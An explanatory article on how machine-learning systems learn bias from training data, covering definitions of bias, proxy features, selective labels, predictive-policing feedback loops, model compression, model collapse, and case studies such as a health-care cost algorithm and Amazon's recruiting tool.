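# Bias and unethical decisions that AI systems learn from their training data, with utility operations as a case

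## What does it mean for an AI system to learn bias from data?

Algorithmic bias is a systematic tendency in a computer system to produce results that are wrong, unequal or unfair. In AI systems, it often comes from the training data. Lenders use such systems to predict who will repay a loan, courts to predict which defendants will reoffend, and employers to sort job applications. The systems learn from records of earlier cases, from societies where people have not had equal chances. A system that accurately reproduces the patterns in those records can reproduce the inequality too, even when nobody who built or bought it meant to treat anyone worse.

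Writers often conflate several meanings of "bias". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines algorithmic bias as "prejudicial, discriminatory, unjust, inaccurate, or otherwise disparate performance or outcomes", which covers both calculation errors and moral wrongs. Telling them apart requires some understanding of how a system learns from data.

### Learning from past cases

A company might have records of 10,000 people who applied for its sales jobs over the past decade, and want software to rank new applicants. Each record includes the applicant's education, experience, previous jobs and gaps in employment, and whether the company hired them. The company's engineers give these records to a learning algorithm rather than writing the ranking rules by hand. The algorithm searches for a formula that links the facts about each applicant to the hiring outcome. This is called supervised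 learning. The records are the training data, the facts about each applicant are features, and the recorded outcome ("hired" or "not hired") is the label. The resulting formula is the model.

For each new applicant the model produces a score. Write X for the features and Y for the outcome, with Y = 1 for "hired". Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness in machine learning, give the ideal score as

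r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x),

the probability of the outcome among people whose features are x. If 200 past applicants shared a certain set of features and the company hired 60 of them, the score is 0.30. In practice most combinations of features occur once or never, so the algorithm has to generalise from records that are similar without being identical. An applicant's score therefore depends on what happened to other people.

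What a model learns also depends on the label. A model trained on "hired" predicts whom the company's managers would have hired, not who would do the job well. No instrument directly measures how good an employee is. The company could switch to performance reviews, but the data would then inherit any prejudice in the managers' reviews, as the textbook's *Introduction* points out.

A model can still be worth using. Statistical predictions beat expert judgement in many direct comparisons on fixed tasks. Barocas and colleagues cite a 2002 study of mortgage lending by Gates, Perry and Zorn, which found that automated assessment was more accurate and less racially unequal.

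### Three meanings of "bias"

*Algorithmic bias* (Fazelpour and Danks, 2021), an overview of the philosophical questions, defines bias in its most neutral sense as a systematic deviation from some norm. The word's meaning varies with the norm the speaker has in mind.

Statisticians call an estimate biased if its average differs from the true value of the quantity it aims to estimate. A hiring model would be biased in this sense if it gave applicants with foreign degrees an average 0.3 probability of being hired when the company in fact hires half of them. It would also be biased if its predictions were 0.1 too low for everybody, since the definition does not involve social groups. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) uses "statistical bias" somewhat differently, to mean a systematic mismatch between the training data and the world as it currently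 is, such as missing people or faulty measurements.

Other people use "bias" to mean unequal results between groups. In 2016 the Bloomberg journalists Ingold and Soper examined Amazon's free same-day delivery. They found that in many US cities, the share of Black residents whose neighbourhood qualified was less than half the share among White residents. Amazon said that it had designed the system around efficiency and cost, and that race was not an explicit factor. Outsiders do not know how the system works or whether it uses machine learning. Even if every cost estimate behind the choice of neighbourhoods was correct, the results would still be unequal.

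An overall error rate can conceal differences between groups. *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (Ruf and Detyniecki, 2021) describes a hypothetical model that checks insurance claims for fraud and wrongly flags 12 of 42 honest claims (29%). It wrongly flags 6 of 28 honest claims from men (21%) and 6 of 14 from women (43%), although men and women in the example commit fraud equally often.

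The remaining meaning of bias is unfair treatment, which is judged by a moral norm. Unequal results can be a sign of unfairness without proving it. Barocas and colleagues remark that Amazon's system would not have caused a similar outcry if it had favoured ZIP codes ending in an odd digit. The racial gap was troubling because it followed a long history of prejudice and segregation and might help to prolong their effects. Fairness also depends on how a model is used. Fazelpour and Danks describe a model that predicts which students will succeed, as measured by first-year grades. If minority students face extra difficulties that year, a university may disadvantage them by awarding financial aid based on these predictions, but may help them by using the same predictions to decide who gets extra support.

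### How an accurate model can support an unfair decision

Suppose the sales company replaces the label "hired" with "met the sales target in the first year", which it can measure without error, but its managers have for years given the best client accounts to men. Among past employees with a certain background, 60% of the men and 40% of the women met the target. A model that gives men with this background a score of 0.6 and women 0.4 matches the company's records exactly. If the company now hires everyone who scores above 0.5, it hires every man with that background and none of the women, even though the gap in the records was 20 percentage points.

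Deleting sex from the features may not help much. *Classification* shows that many features, each differing only slightly between two groups, can together identify a person's group with high accuracy. The model can therefore use the remaining features to produce nearly the same scores.

Nothing in this example is biased in the statistical sense. Mitchell and colleagues similarly point out that even perfectly measured crime rates would reflect society's inequalities, including its choices about what to define as a crime. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* applies the point to lending. Black Americans have on average less wealth and income than White Americans. If past injustice caused that difference, a bank that lends according to accurate financial data may add a new disadvantage to the old one. The philosopher Deborah Hellman calls this compounding injustice.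 She argues that anyone dealing with victims of an injustice has a moral reason not to carry it into other areas of their lives, though other reasons can outweigh that reason.

Benjamin Eva, also a philosopher, puts more weight on accuracy. He holds that the average scores of two groups should track the real difference between them, because it would be unfair to treat the groups as equally risky when one is riskier. The encyclopedia's counterexample is airport security, where everyone's bag is scanned although passengers do not pose equal risks, and the procedure seems fair because it treats everyone equally. In the sales example, Eva's principle is a better defense of the scores than of the rejections, because the scores forecast what will happen if managers keep giving the best accounts to men but contain no information about what women would sell with the same accounts.

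A score can harm someone only when people act on it, and the harm depends largely on what they do. COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, wrongly rates Black defendants as high risk more often than White defendants. Several scholars have argued that this is unfair if a high score leads to jail, but not if it leads to an offer of helpful services. The sales company could likewise use its scores to decide who should get better accounts.

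The threshold also involves a moral choice. Let a be the company's loss from hiring someone who misses the target, and b its loss from turning away someone who would have met it. For an applicant with score r, hiring carries an expected loss of (1 − r)a and rejection an expected loss of rb, so hiring has the lower expected loss when r > a/(a + b). Equal losses give the threshold of 0.5. If a bad hire is three times as harmful to the company as a missed good one, the threshold rises to 0.75 and the company hires neither the men nor the women. The harm a rejection does to the applicant is included only if somebody decides to count it. Even then, Mitchell and colleagues note, standard evaluations assume that the same error does the same harm to everyone, so refusing a loan for an education counts as no worse than refusing one for a holiday home.

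A skewed prediction becomes an unethical decision when someone acts on it in a way that puts people at a real disadvantage without adequate justification. The sales company's justification is poor, because it could stop reserving the best accounts for men.

### What makes discrimination wrong

Philosophers often start from a neutral definition of discrimination, one that leaves open when and why it is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination*, for example, defines it as disadvantaging someone because of a trait they have.

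One answer is that discrimination is wrong because it harms people. They lose jobs, homes and income, and on some versions of this account the wrong is worse when the people affected are already badly off, since many small acts add up to a lasting disadvantage for a group. The account suits automated decisions well, because one model can repeat the same small disadvantage thousands of times. It has difficulty explaining a case where a manager fires a woman because he dislikes women, she finds a better-paid job, and nobody ever learns his motive. He seems to have wronged her even though she is no worse off overall.

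Accounts based on disrespect explain that case easily. Some locate the wrong in a belief that the victim has lower moral worth, while Benjamin Eidelson locates it in a failure to give the victim's interests equal weight. Such accounts are hard to apply to software. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017) observes that automated systems may never discriminate if discrimination requires the decision-maker to feel something like contempt or animosity. But we can still judge the conduct of the company that chose the model. Sophia Moreau argues that people who unjustifiably disadvantage a group without meaning to can be negligent, because they have not treated its members' interests as being as important as their own. An employer who never checks whom its model rejects could be at fault in this way. Hellman's account of disrespect does not depend on anyone's state of mind, since she holds that an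 act can demean people through its public meaning.

Another objection to discrimination is that it is arbitrary, because it rests on traits irrelevant to the decision. Suppose a bank's training data happen to include several borrowers named Jamila who all defaulted, and the model learns to mark down applicants with that name. Kathleen Creel and Hellman argue that such an arbitrary rule is not a moral concern in itself, but becomes one when every lender uses the same model or trains on the same faulty data, so that people named Jamila cannot borrow anywhere. This objection does not apply to the sales company, because sex did predict sales there. Objections to its decisions have to rest on harm, disrespect or compounded injustice.

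In *Wrongful Discrimination*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2025) reviews accounts of wrongful discrimination based on harm, disrespect and unequal social relations, and judges that all of them explain algorithmic discrimination less well than the standard cases. He doubts that any single account will succeed. The disagreement matters less than it might for judging AI systems, because several of the accounts do not require intent. For example, a woman whom the company rejects because of its old habits loses the job whether or not anyone intended that.

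### Direct discrimination and disparate impact

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, a trait such as race, sex, age or disability on which the law restricts unequal treatment. A hiring model that takes sex as a feature and lowers women's scores for it discriminates directly. Disparate impact, which many countries call indirect discrimination, occurs when a rule that does not mention the characteristic still puts one group at a greater disadvantage. Requiring a high-school diploma can have this effect where fewer Black people than White people have finished high school, even if the employer never considers race. A model that marks down gaps in employment could similarly disadvantage women who have taken time off to raise children.

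Both direct discrimination and disparate impact can be intentional or unintentional. A manager with an unconscious prejudice can discriminate directly without meaning to, and one who wants to keep women out can do so indirectly by setting a minimum height. Justification matters particularly for disparate impact. If firefighters need to be tall, some philosophers say a height rule is not indirect discrimination, while others say it is but that safety justifies it. Eidelson would reserve the word "discrimination" for the direct kind, though he sees good reasons for the law to forbid unjustified disparate impact too.

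Learned models make it harder to tell whether a decision discriminates by sex or by a trait that correlates with sex. Suppose a model marks down graduates of certain women's colleges because few earlier hires from those colleges did well at the company. Nearly everyone it marks down for this is a woman, but most women went to other colleges and are unaffected. The US Supreme Court considered a similar pattern in a 1979 case about hiring preference for veterans. Almost all veterans were men, but the court declined to treat veteran status as a proxy for sex, partly because the non-veterans included many men.

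### Utilities and their decisions

A utility is a company or public body that supplies a basic service such as electricity, gas or water. Usually a single network of wires or pipes serves everyone in an area, so most customers cannot switch to a rival network. In many countries, a public regulator oversees prices and standards of service.

Utilities use AI to forecast demand for electricity or water so that they can plan supply. They also use it to predict which pipes, cables and transformers are likely to fail, which helps them decide what to inspect, repair or replace first. Other models identify meters that may show theft or a fault, or group customers by consumption pattern, risk of not paying, or likely need for help with bills. Much of the data comes from smart meters, which record consumption at short intervals and send it to the utility. In the terms used for the hiring example, a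 model that selects homes for inspection might have past consumption as a feature and "theft found" as its label.

Even records about water pipes can reflect differences between the people who depend on them, such as race or sex, because of how the records were collected. The city of Boston collected data on potholes through Street Bump, an app that detected bumps with the sensors in drivers' smartphones. Kate Crawford pointed out that smartphones were less common in poorer districts and in areas with many elderly residents, so the data reflected who owned a phone as well as where the road was broken.

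## How does unequal history become an unequal prediction?

Two models can treat women worse for different reasons. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) illustrates this with hypothetical examples. A medical researcher's model for detecting heart attacks misses more cases in women than in men because its training data contains too few women. She adds records of more women who had heart attacks and retrains the model, and it improves. Her co-worker's model uses CVs to predict how suitable job candidates are, and was trained on ratings that people gave to earlier candidates. It scores women lower, so he also adds many more women to the data, but the model's behaviour stays the same. The people who rated the candidates had marked women down, and the added ratings repeated that error.

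Suresh and Guttag classify seven sources of harm by the stage at which each arises. Historical bias already exists in the world the data come from. Representation bias arises in choosing whom to collect data on, measurement bias in recording their features and labels, and aggregation bias in fitting one model to groups that differ. Learning bias comes from the training method, and evaluation bias comes from testing on unsuitable data. Deployment bias comes from using a model for something other than its intended purpose, as when judges use a reoffending risk score to help decide the length of a sentence.

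Their notation makes the difference between the two co-workers precise. Let X and Y be the features and outcome that the developer cares about, across everyone the model is meant for. A sampling step, s, selects some of these people. Two measurement steps, r and t, turn X and Y into the recorded versions X′ and Y′. The algorithm then learns a function from X′ to Y′, although the developer needs one from X to Y. Collecting more records changes s but not r or t, so it was enough for the heart-attack model, whose labels were sound, but did not help the hiring model.

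### Accurate records and misleading labels

Historical bias is inequality in the world that accurate records carry into the training data, as with the sales company that gave its best accounts to men. It also affects word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that software learns from large collections of text to represent the meanings of words. Suresh and Guttag cite work by Garg and colleagues, who found that embeddings learned from a given decade's text reproduce that decade's stereotypes.

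A model fitted to such records matches them, so comparing its predictions with the records will not reveal a problem. Somebody has to decide whether the system should pass the pattern on. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019), an earlier version of the framework, gives the example of image searches for "CEO". Women led 5% of Fortune 500 companies in 2018, but Google chose to show a higher proportion of women than that.

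Label bias is different because the records misstate the true outcome more for one group than for another. Suresh and Guttag count this as a form of measurement bias. It often enters through a proxy, a feature or label that stands in for something else. For example, an arrest may stand in for a crime committed, and in health care, a patient's future costs may stand in for future medical need.

### What happens when the protected characteristic is deleted

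Suppose groups A and B are equal in size and equally qualified, but past managers hired 80% of the qualified applicants from A and 40% of those from B. A model trained with group membership as a feature and "hired" as the label learns these rates. It gives qualified applicants from A a score of 0.80 and those from B a score of 0.40.

The company now deletes group membership but keeps the postcode, which matches a person's group 90% of the time. Among qualified applicants in A's postcode, nine in ten belong to A and one in ten to B, so the model learns

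0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.76.

In B's postcode, the model learns a score of 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.44. Some members of each group live in the other's postcode, so qualified applicants from A score 0.9 × 0.76 + 0.1 × 0.44 = 0.728 on average, and those from B score 0.472. The gap between the groups has fallen from 0.40 to about 0.26.

| Features available to the model | Average score, qualified A | Average score, qualified B | Gap | Qualified applicants scoring above 0.5 |
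|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group membership | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | All of A, none of B |
| Postcode only | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 90% of A, 10% of B |
| Neither | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | All of both |

The last column matters more to applicants than the gap in scores. If the company interviews everyone above 0.5, the model without group membership still produces a difference of 80 percentage points, twice as large as the one the managers produced. It also newly excludes qualified members of A who live in B's postcode, because they score 0.44.

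If the postcode matches the group a fraction q of the time, the gap in average scores is 0.40 × (2q − 1)². A postcode that matched only 70% of the time would leave a gap of 0.06. But a real applicant's file combines many such features, so deleting the protected characteristic weakens the managers' pattern without removing it. How much it weakens depends on what else is in the file. Ruf and Detyniecki call the deletion rule "anti-classification" and describe it as firmly rooted in current legal standards, which date from statistical models with far fewer features.

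The example also shows that extra data can do harm. Postcode is unrelated to being qualified here, but adding it to the model improves predictions of who was hired, so a developer using an ordinary accuracy check would have reason to keep it. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes work on this problem in risk scores by Julian Nyarko and two Harvard colleagues. They criticise what they call the "kitchen sink" approach of giving a model every available feature on the assumption that more information cannot hurt. The assumption fails when the label is a poor measure of what the developer wants to know, because some features predict the label's errors.

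### Unequal measurement and pooled groups

Unequal measurement can distort features as well as labels. Suresh and Guttag give the example of a firm that uses recorded mistakes to judge factory workers. Suppose workers at each of two sites make 10 mistakes per thousand items, but supervisors watch one site more closely and catch 8 mistakes there and 4 at the other. A model trained on these records will predict twice as many mistakes at the closely watched site. If the firm responds by watching that site even more closely, the difference in the records will grow.

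The 2019 version of the framework states that purely random errors cancel out given enough data. This is true of random errors in a numerical label, which average to zero, but random errors in a feature weaken the link that the model finds between that feature and the outcome. If a bank has patchy income records for recent immigrants, income will be a weaker predictor of whether they repay, and a model that takes this into account will pull the scores of well-paid and badly paid immigrants towards the same average, which puts the creditworthy ones at a disadvantage.

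Aggregation bias occurs when P(Y | X), the probability of the outcome given the features, differs between groups but a single model is used for all of them. It can arise even when every measurement is right. Suresh and Guttag cite HbA1c, a blood test for diabetes, whose levels differ in complex ways across ethnic groups and between the sexes. If a certain reading means a 30% risk of complications in one group and 50% in another, a model trained on equal numbers of patients from each predicts 40%, which is wrong for both groups. If the first group makes up 90% of the patients, the model predicts 32%, which is nearly right for that group but far too low for the other.

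A developer can repair this by letting the model use group membership, which would be impossible under the advice to delete protected characteristics. Group membership helps the model interpret the diabetes test correctly, but in the hiring example it helped the model reproduce prejudice in the label. The developer has to know which situation applies and may not be able to tell from the data alone.

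### People missing from the data

A training set can contain correct records and still cover the wrong mix of people. Covariate shift is the simplest case. If "train" marks the training data and "use" the population where the model is put to work, then

P_train(X) ≠ P_use(X), while P_train(Y | X) = P_use(Y | X).

Sometimes the mix of cases in the training data differs from the mix where the model is used, but a case with given features has the same chance of the outcome in both. One example is ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs for training image-recognition systems. About 45% of its images came from the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China. Shankar and colleagues, whom Suresh and Guttag cite, found that a model trained on it was worse at recognising a "bridegroom" in pictures from Pakistan or India. The training data had few pictures of men in South Asian wedding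 clothes, although "bridegroom" is the correct label for such a picture wherever the model is used.

Covariate shift harms predictions when the model is too simple or has too few examples of some kinds of case. A flexible model with plenty of examples of every kind avoids the harm because it can learn each probability separately. An algorithm that fits a straight line to a curved relationship will fit best where most of the records are. Small groups also produce less accurate estimates. A rate near 50% is typically off by about 1.6 percentage points when estimated from 950 people, and by about 7 points when estimated from 50. A minority can therefore get worse predictions even when the sample matches the population exactly. Suresh and Guttag give the example of pregnant people, who may make up only 5% of a medical dataset of adults aged 18 to 40.

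Selective labels are outcomes that can be observed only for cases selected by an earlier decision. A bank, for example, sees who repays only among the people it lent to. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) lists other examples: employers learn how well people work only after hiring them, police discover crime only where they patrol, and reoffending can be observed only among prisoners who have been released. The same is true of electricity theft when a company learns about it only from the meters it inspected.

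A bank's records show whether applicants with recorded features X repaid (Y) only if the bank granted the loan (D = 1). The records therefore give P(Y | X, D = 1), but a model for new applicants needs P(Y | X). The two are equal if loan officers decided on the recorded features alone, and the problem then reduces to covariate shift. They can differ if the officers also used unrecorded information. In a hypothetical district, half of the applicants have an employer who vouched for them in person. Of these, 90% would repay, compared with 50% of the others, so the true rate for the district is 70%. If the officers lent only to applicants whose employers vouched for them, the records show a 90% repayment rate, and a model trained on them will score every applicant from the district at 0.90. Testing the model on other loans from the same records won't expose the error, because those borrowers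 were selected in the same way. Strict lending in the past can therefore make a group look safer than it is, while refusing everyone in a group leaves no repayment data to train on.

### Feedback loops

Selective labels become a more serious problem when the model makes the decisions, because its predictions then shape its next round of training data. Predictive policing is the best-studied example of this feedback loop. PredPol, which several US police departments have used, forecasts where crime will occur and marks small areas for extra patrols. It gives each area a baseline rate and adds a boost for every recorded incident, which fades over time like the risk of aftershocks following an earthquake. The Markup (2021), a US news organisation, reported the company's argument that leaving out race data "eliminates the possibility for privacy or civil rights violations" seen with other systems.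 The postcode example gives a reason to doubt this, because the algorithm relies mainly on location.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested the algorithm on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. They estimated where drug use took place by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's residents. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times more common in two clusters of mostly non-white, low-income neighbourhoods than elsewhere. Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm for every day of 2011 and found that it would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal.

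That result came from biased records alone, without feedback. Lum and Isaac then added a feedback loop. They assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and they fed the extra crimes back into the data. The predicted crime rate in the targeted places rose further and further above the rate elsewhere.

Critics objected that PredPol does not forecast drug crime and that it uses crime reports, not arrests. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, from the non-profit Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), Lum replied that the Oakland data included reports that led to no arrest. She and Isaac had chosen drug crime because health surveys offer an independent check on it. She also pointed out that the feedback loop does not depend on their estimates of drug use, since extra patrols would make even a representative set of records unrepresentative.

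Ensign and colleagues used a simplified model to prove why this happens. An urn contains red balls for crimes recorded in area A and black balls for crimes recorded in area B. Each day the police draw a ball, send their one officer to the matching area, and put the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the police add another ball of that colour. The share of red balls is the model's current estimate of the share of crime that occurs in A.

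If both areas have the same crime rate, the urn never finds this out. Starting from one ball of each colour, it settles on a random share, and every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If the rates differ even slightly, say 10% in A and 11% in B, the outcome is worse: the share of black balls approaches 100%, and the officer ends up going only to B. To see why, let n_A and n_B be the numbers of balls and λ_A and λ_B the crime rates. The chance that the next new ball is red is

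n_A λ_A / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B).

With equal numbers of balls, the formula gives A 10/21, or 47.6%, which is the correct share. Once the urn reaches that share, the formula gives A 45.2%, because A now has fewer visits as well as fewer crimes, and the model counts the difference in crime again at every step.

The correction is to draw a second ball whenever the officer finds a crime, and to add a new ball only if the two drawn balls differ in colour. If p is the current share of red balls, the chance of adding a red one becomes p × λ_A × (1 − p), and the chance of adding a black one becomes (1 − p) × λ_B × p. Both include the factor p(1 − p), so new balls are added in the ratio of the true crime rates, however the officer's time is divided. In practice, this means discarding records in proportion to patrols. If two areas have equal crime and the police spend 90% of their time in A, they will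 find nine crimes there for every one in B. Discarding 90% of the records from A and 10% of those from B leaves 0.9 records from A for every 0.9 from B.

Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn on the Oakland data. The area with the most recorded drug incidents had 609 and a randomly chosen area had 7, although their estimated daily drug incidents were much closer, at 3.69 and 2.36. By those estimates, the first area should have received 61% of the patrols sent to the two areas, but without the correction it eventually received all of them. With the correction, the urn appeared to converge on the right share. Filtering the records the same way also brought PredPol's forecasts close to the right ratio, though they remained noisy.

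Residents' crime reports do not depend on where the officer goes, so they weaken the loop. Between the two areas with the most recorded incidents, the correct share of patrols for the first was 56.7%. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives about 60%, which is much closer to the correct share than 100%. This assumes that residents everywhere report the same proportion of crimes. Akpinar and colleagues dropped that assumption in a simulation of Bogotá and found that the models predicted fewer hot spots in districts where victims seldom go to the police, regardless of how much crime there was.

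Field evidence is scarcer than simulation. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, used a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. Each day, either an algorithm or a human analyst chose the 20 target areas on the map given to officers. The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. The algorithm worked from reported burglaries and car crimes, and Brantingham and colleagues warn that "pessimism may be warranted" if police applied such a system to arrests or to crimes that officers have discretion over. The trial is good evidence that this algorithm was no worse than the analysts over six to eight months. However, both could have been sending officers to the same over-policed streets, and because the trial switched between them from day to day, it could not measure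 a feedback loop that builds up under one of them.

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared PredPol with ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with many recent crimes. In 300-day simulations of Baltimore, both produced feedback loops. PredPol was more accurate and divided patrols more equally between Black and White neighbourhoods in most scenarios, but its bias tended to grow faster. The direction of the bias depended on which crimes were used as input. With aggravated assaults, PredPol's patrols drifted towards Black neighbourhoods, and with all crimes they mostly drifted towards White ones. Unlike in the urn model, the bias grew unevenly, because real crime patterns shifted during the year. The urn model proves that runaway feedback is possible, but researchers have to measure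 how far it goes in a given city.

### Is bias only a data problem?

In 2020 the AI researcher Yann LeCun wrote on Twitter that machine-learning systems are biased when their data are biased, setting off a heated debate. Suresh and Guttag respond that this is not necessarily false, but that it treats data as fixed and ignores the choices that produced them. Hooker (2021) goes further in *Moving Beyond “Algorithmic Bias Is a Data Problem”*, calling the impartial model a myth and arguing that some design choices do more harm than others on the same data.

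The developer's choice of training objective can make a model less accurate for a minority. Most algorithms minimise the average error over all records, so a group that makes up 5% of the data has 5% of the weight. Suppose a change to the model would lower the majority's average error by 0.01 and raise the minority's by 0.15. The overall error changes by −0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.15 = −0.002, so the algorithm accepts the change. If the developer had weighted the two groups equally, the algorithm would have rejected the change on the same data.

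Limits on a model's size can have a similar effect, because a smaller model tends to keep the most common patterns. Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, studied pruning, which removes some of a network's weights so that it can run on a phone or other small device. They trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond women made up 14% of the training set and blond men 0.85%. Removing 95% of the weights reduced overall accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%. But the share of people without blond hair whom the network labelled blond (the false positive rate) rose by 49.5% for men and 6.3% for women.

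These are relative increases, which exaggerate the contrast. The men's false positive rate rose from 0.9% to about 1.4%, and the women's from 4.1% to about 4.4%. The networks also overlooked more blond people after pruning, and in percentage points this error grew more for women (from 19% to 27%) than for men (from 63% to 68%). The experiment shows that compression redistributes errors in a way that can't be seen from overall accuracy, but which group loses more depends on the type of error measured.

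The method of compression also matters. Quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision, changed the networks' usual answer for about 400 photographs, while pruning 95% of the weights changed it for about 5,000. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) reports that networks can lose up to 90% of their weights without added bias if engineers train and fine-tune them suitably. Suresh and Guttag cite a similar result for differential privacy, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one person in its training data. It does this partly by reducing the influence of unusual records, and the model becomes less accurate for under-represented groups.

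Policing researchers also disagree about whether unfair forecasts come from the data or the model. Semsar and colleagues recount that Akpinar's group blamed the data, while Chapman and colleagues blamed the model because PredPol produced hot spots even from randomly scattered crimes. The hot spots disappeared when Chapman's group switched off the feedback. Semsar and colleagues object that switching off the feedback changed the data going into the model but not the model, so the result is weak evidence against the model. The urn with two equal areas is a clearer test. It starts with one record from each area and every record is accurate, but it still settles on a lopsided prediction because of the rule for collecting and using new records.

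Bias is therefore not only a data problem, although skewed data usually contribute to it. Pruning would have had less scope to treat blond men differently if they had not been so rare in the photographs. Hooker argues that repairing the data is often impossible. As *Bias in the Machine?* summarises the argument, developers would have to know in advance which characteristics matter and have them reliably labelled throughout the dataset, and they seldom do. Changing the objective or the compression method may then be cheaper than collecting better records.

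### Models trained on the output of other models

A newer kind of feedback loop involves language models, which learn to produce text by predicting the next word in large collections of writing. A growing share of the text on the web comes from such models, and later models train on it. Repeated training on generated text can cause "model collapse", in which rare words and ideas gradually disappear. Stereotypes could grow in the same way. Suppose that 80% of the engineers' biographies a model learns from use "he". Generating text at a temperature of 0.9, a common setting that slightly favours likely words, would raise this share to about 82%. If each new model learned from the previous model's text and used the same setting, the share would reach 91% after five rounds.

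Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested whether bias grows when a model trains on its own output. They trained a small language model, with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 human-written biographies spread evenly over 28 professions. They then had the model write new biographies, trained it on those, and repeated the cycle five times. After each round, they had it choose between two related professions for real biographies and compared its recall (the share of people in each profession whom it identified correctly) for men and women. Their index of the gap between the sexes was 13.2 after training on the human text.

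When the model continued the openings of real biographies, the index rose to 15.8 after one round and 19.4 after five. When it wrote whole biographies from a few examples, the index peaked at 18.8 in the second round and fell to 13.5 by the fifth. By then the model scored about 25% on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, no better than guessing, so the smaller gap is hardly an improvement. The model's rate of preferring stereotyped sentences, measured separately, showed no clear trend in either setup.

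Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the usual signs of model collapse appear. The first-round results support this conclusion, since the gap widened in both setups while the knowledge score fell by less than two points. After that, general ability declined too, with a sharp drop in the third round. The model's other measure of performance, how well it predicted its training text, improved throughout, but generated text is easier to predict than human writing. The experiment is an extreme case because each round replaced the previous training text with newly generated biographies. Earlier studies found that keeping enough human writing in the training data can weaken or prevent model collapse.

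## What happened when biased records guided real decisions?

Outsiders can seldom see a commercial model's training data, so they can show that its results are unequal but usually have to guess why. In one exception, from an American hospital, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, had the features, label and scores of a model used across the United States, and the medical records of the patients it scored.

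### Spending as a stand-in for illness

The hospital used the model to choose patients for a care programme that offers people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The model was trained to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year, and it based this score on the previous year's insurance claims, which included age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race. A score in the top 3% put a patient forward automatically, and one in the top 45% prompted the patient's doctor to consider the programme.

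The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. A diagnosis enters the records only if a patient sees a doctor, so this count could miss illness among people with poor access to care. But laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, anaemia, kidney failure and high blood pressure.

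The model predicted spending with almost no racial bias. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues list other obstacles to care, including transport, inflexible jobs, distrust of doctors and doctors' own prejudices. Spending therefore understated Black patients' illness relative to White patients', and so did any model that predicted spending accurately.

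To see how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new models on the same patients and features, changing only the outcome each model predicted. They then looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
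| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. That group also included fewer of the most expensive patients, which matters to a hospital that runs the programme partly to save money.

In the study's best-known estimate, which is larger, removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation behind it replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. It used the conditions that patients turned out to have, which are not available when a model makes its predictions, so the table is a better guide to what a new label can achieve.

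The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried a label that combined health with cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

This is strong evidence that the label caused the harm, because only the label differed between the models. The design error was to treat accurate spending records as records of need. Many others had made the same choice. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used models of this kind, it judged them by how well they predicted cost.

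### Hiring people who resemble past employees

Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is better known, but the evidence about it is thinner. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) relied on five anonymous people who knew the project. From 2014, Amazon's engineers built 500 models for different jobs and locations to rate applicants from one to five stars. They trained the models on résumés the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the tool did not treat men and women equally for technical jobs. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

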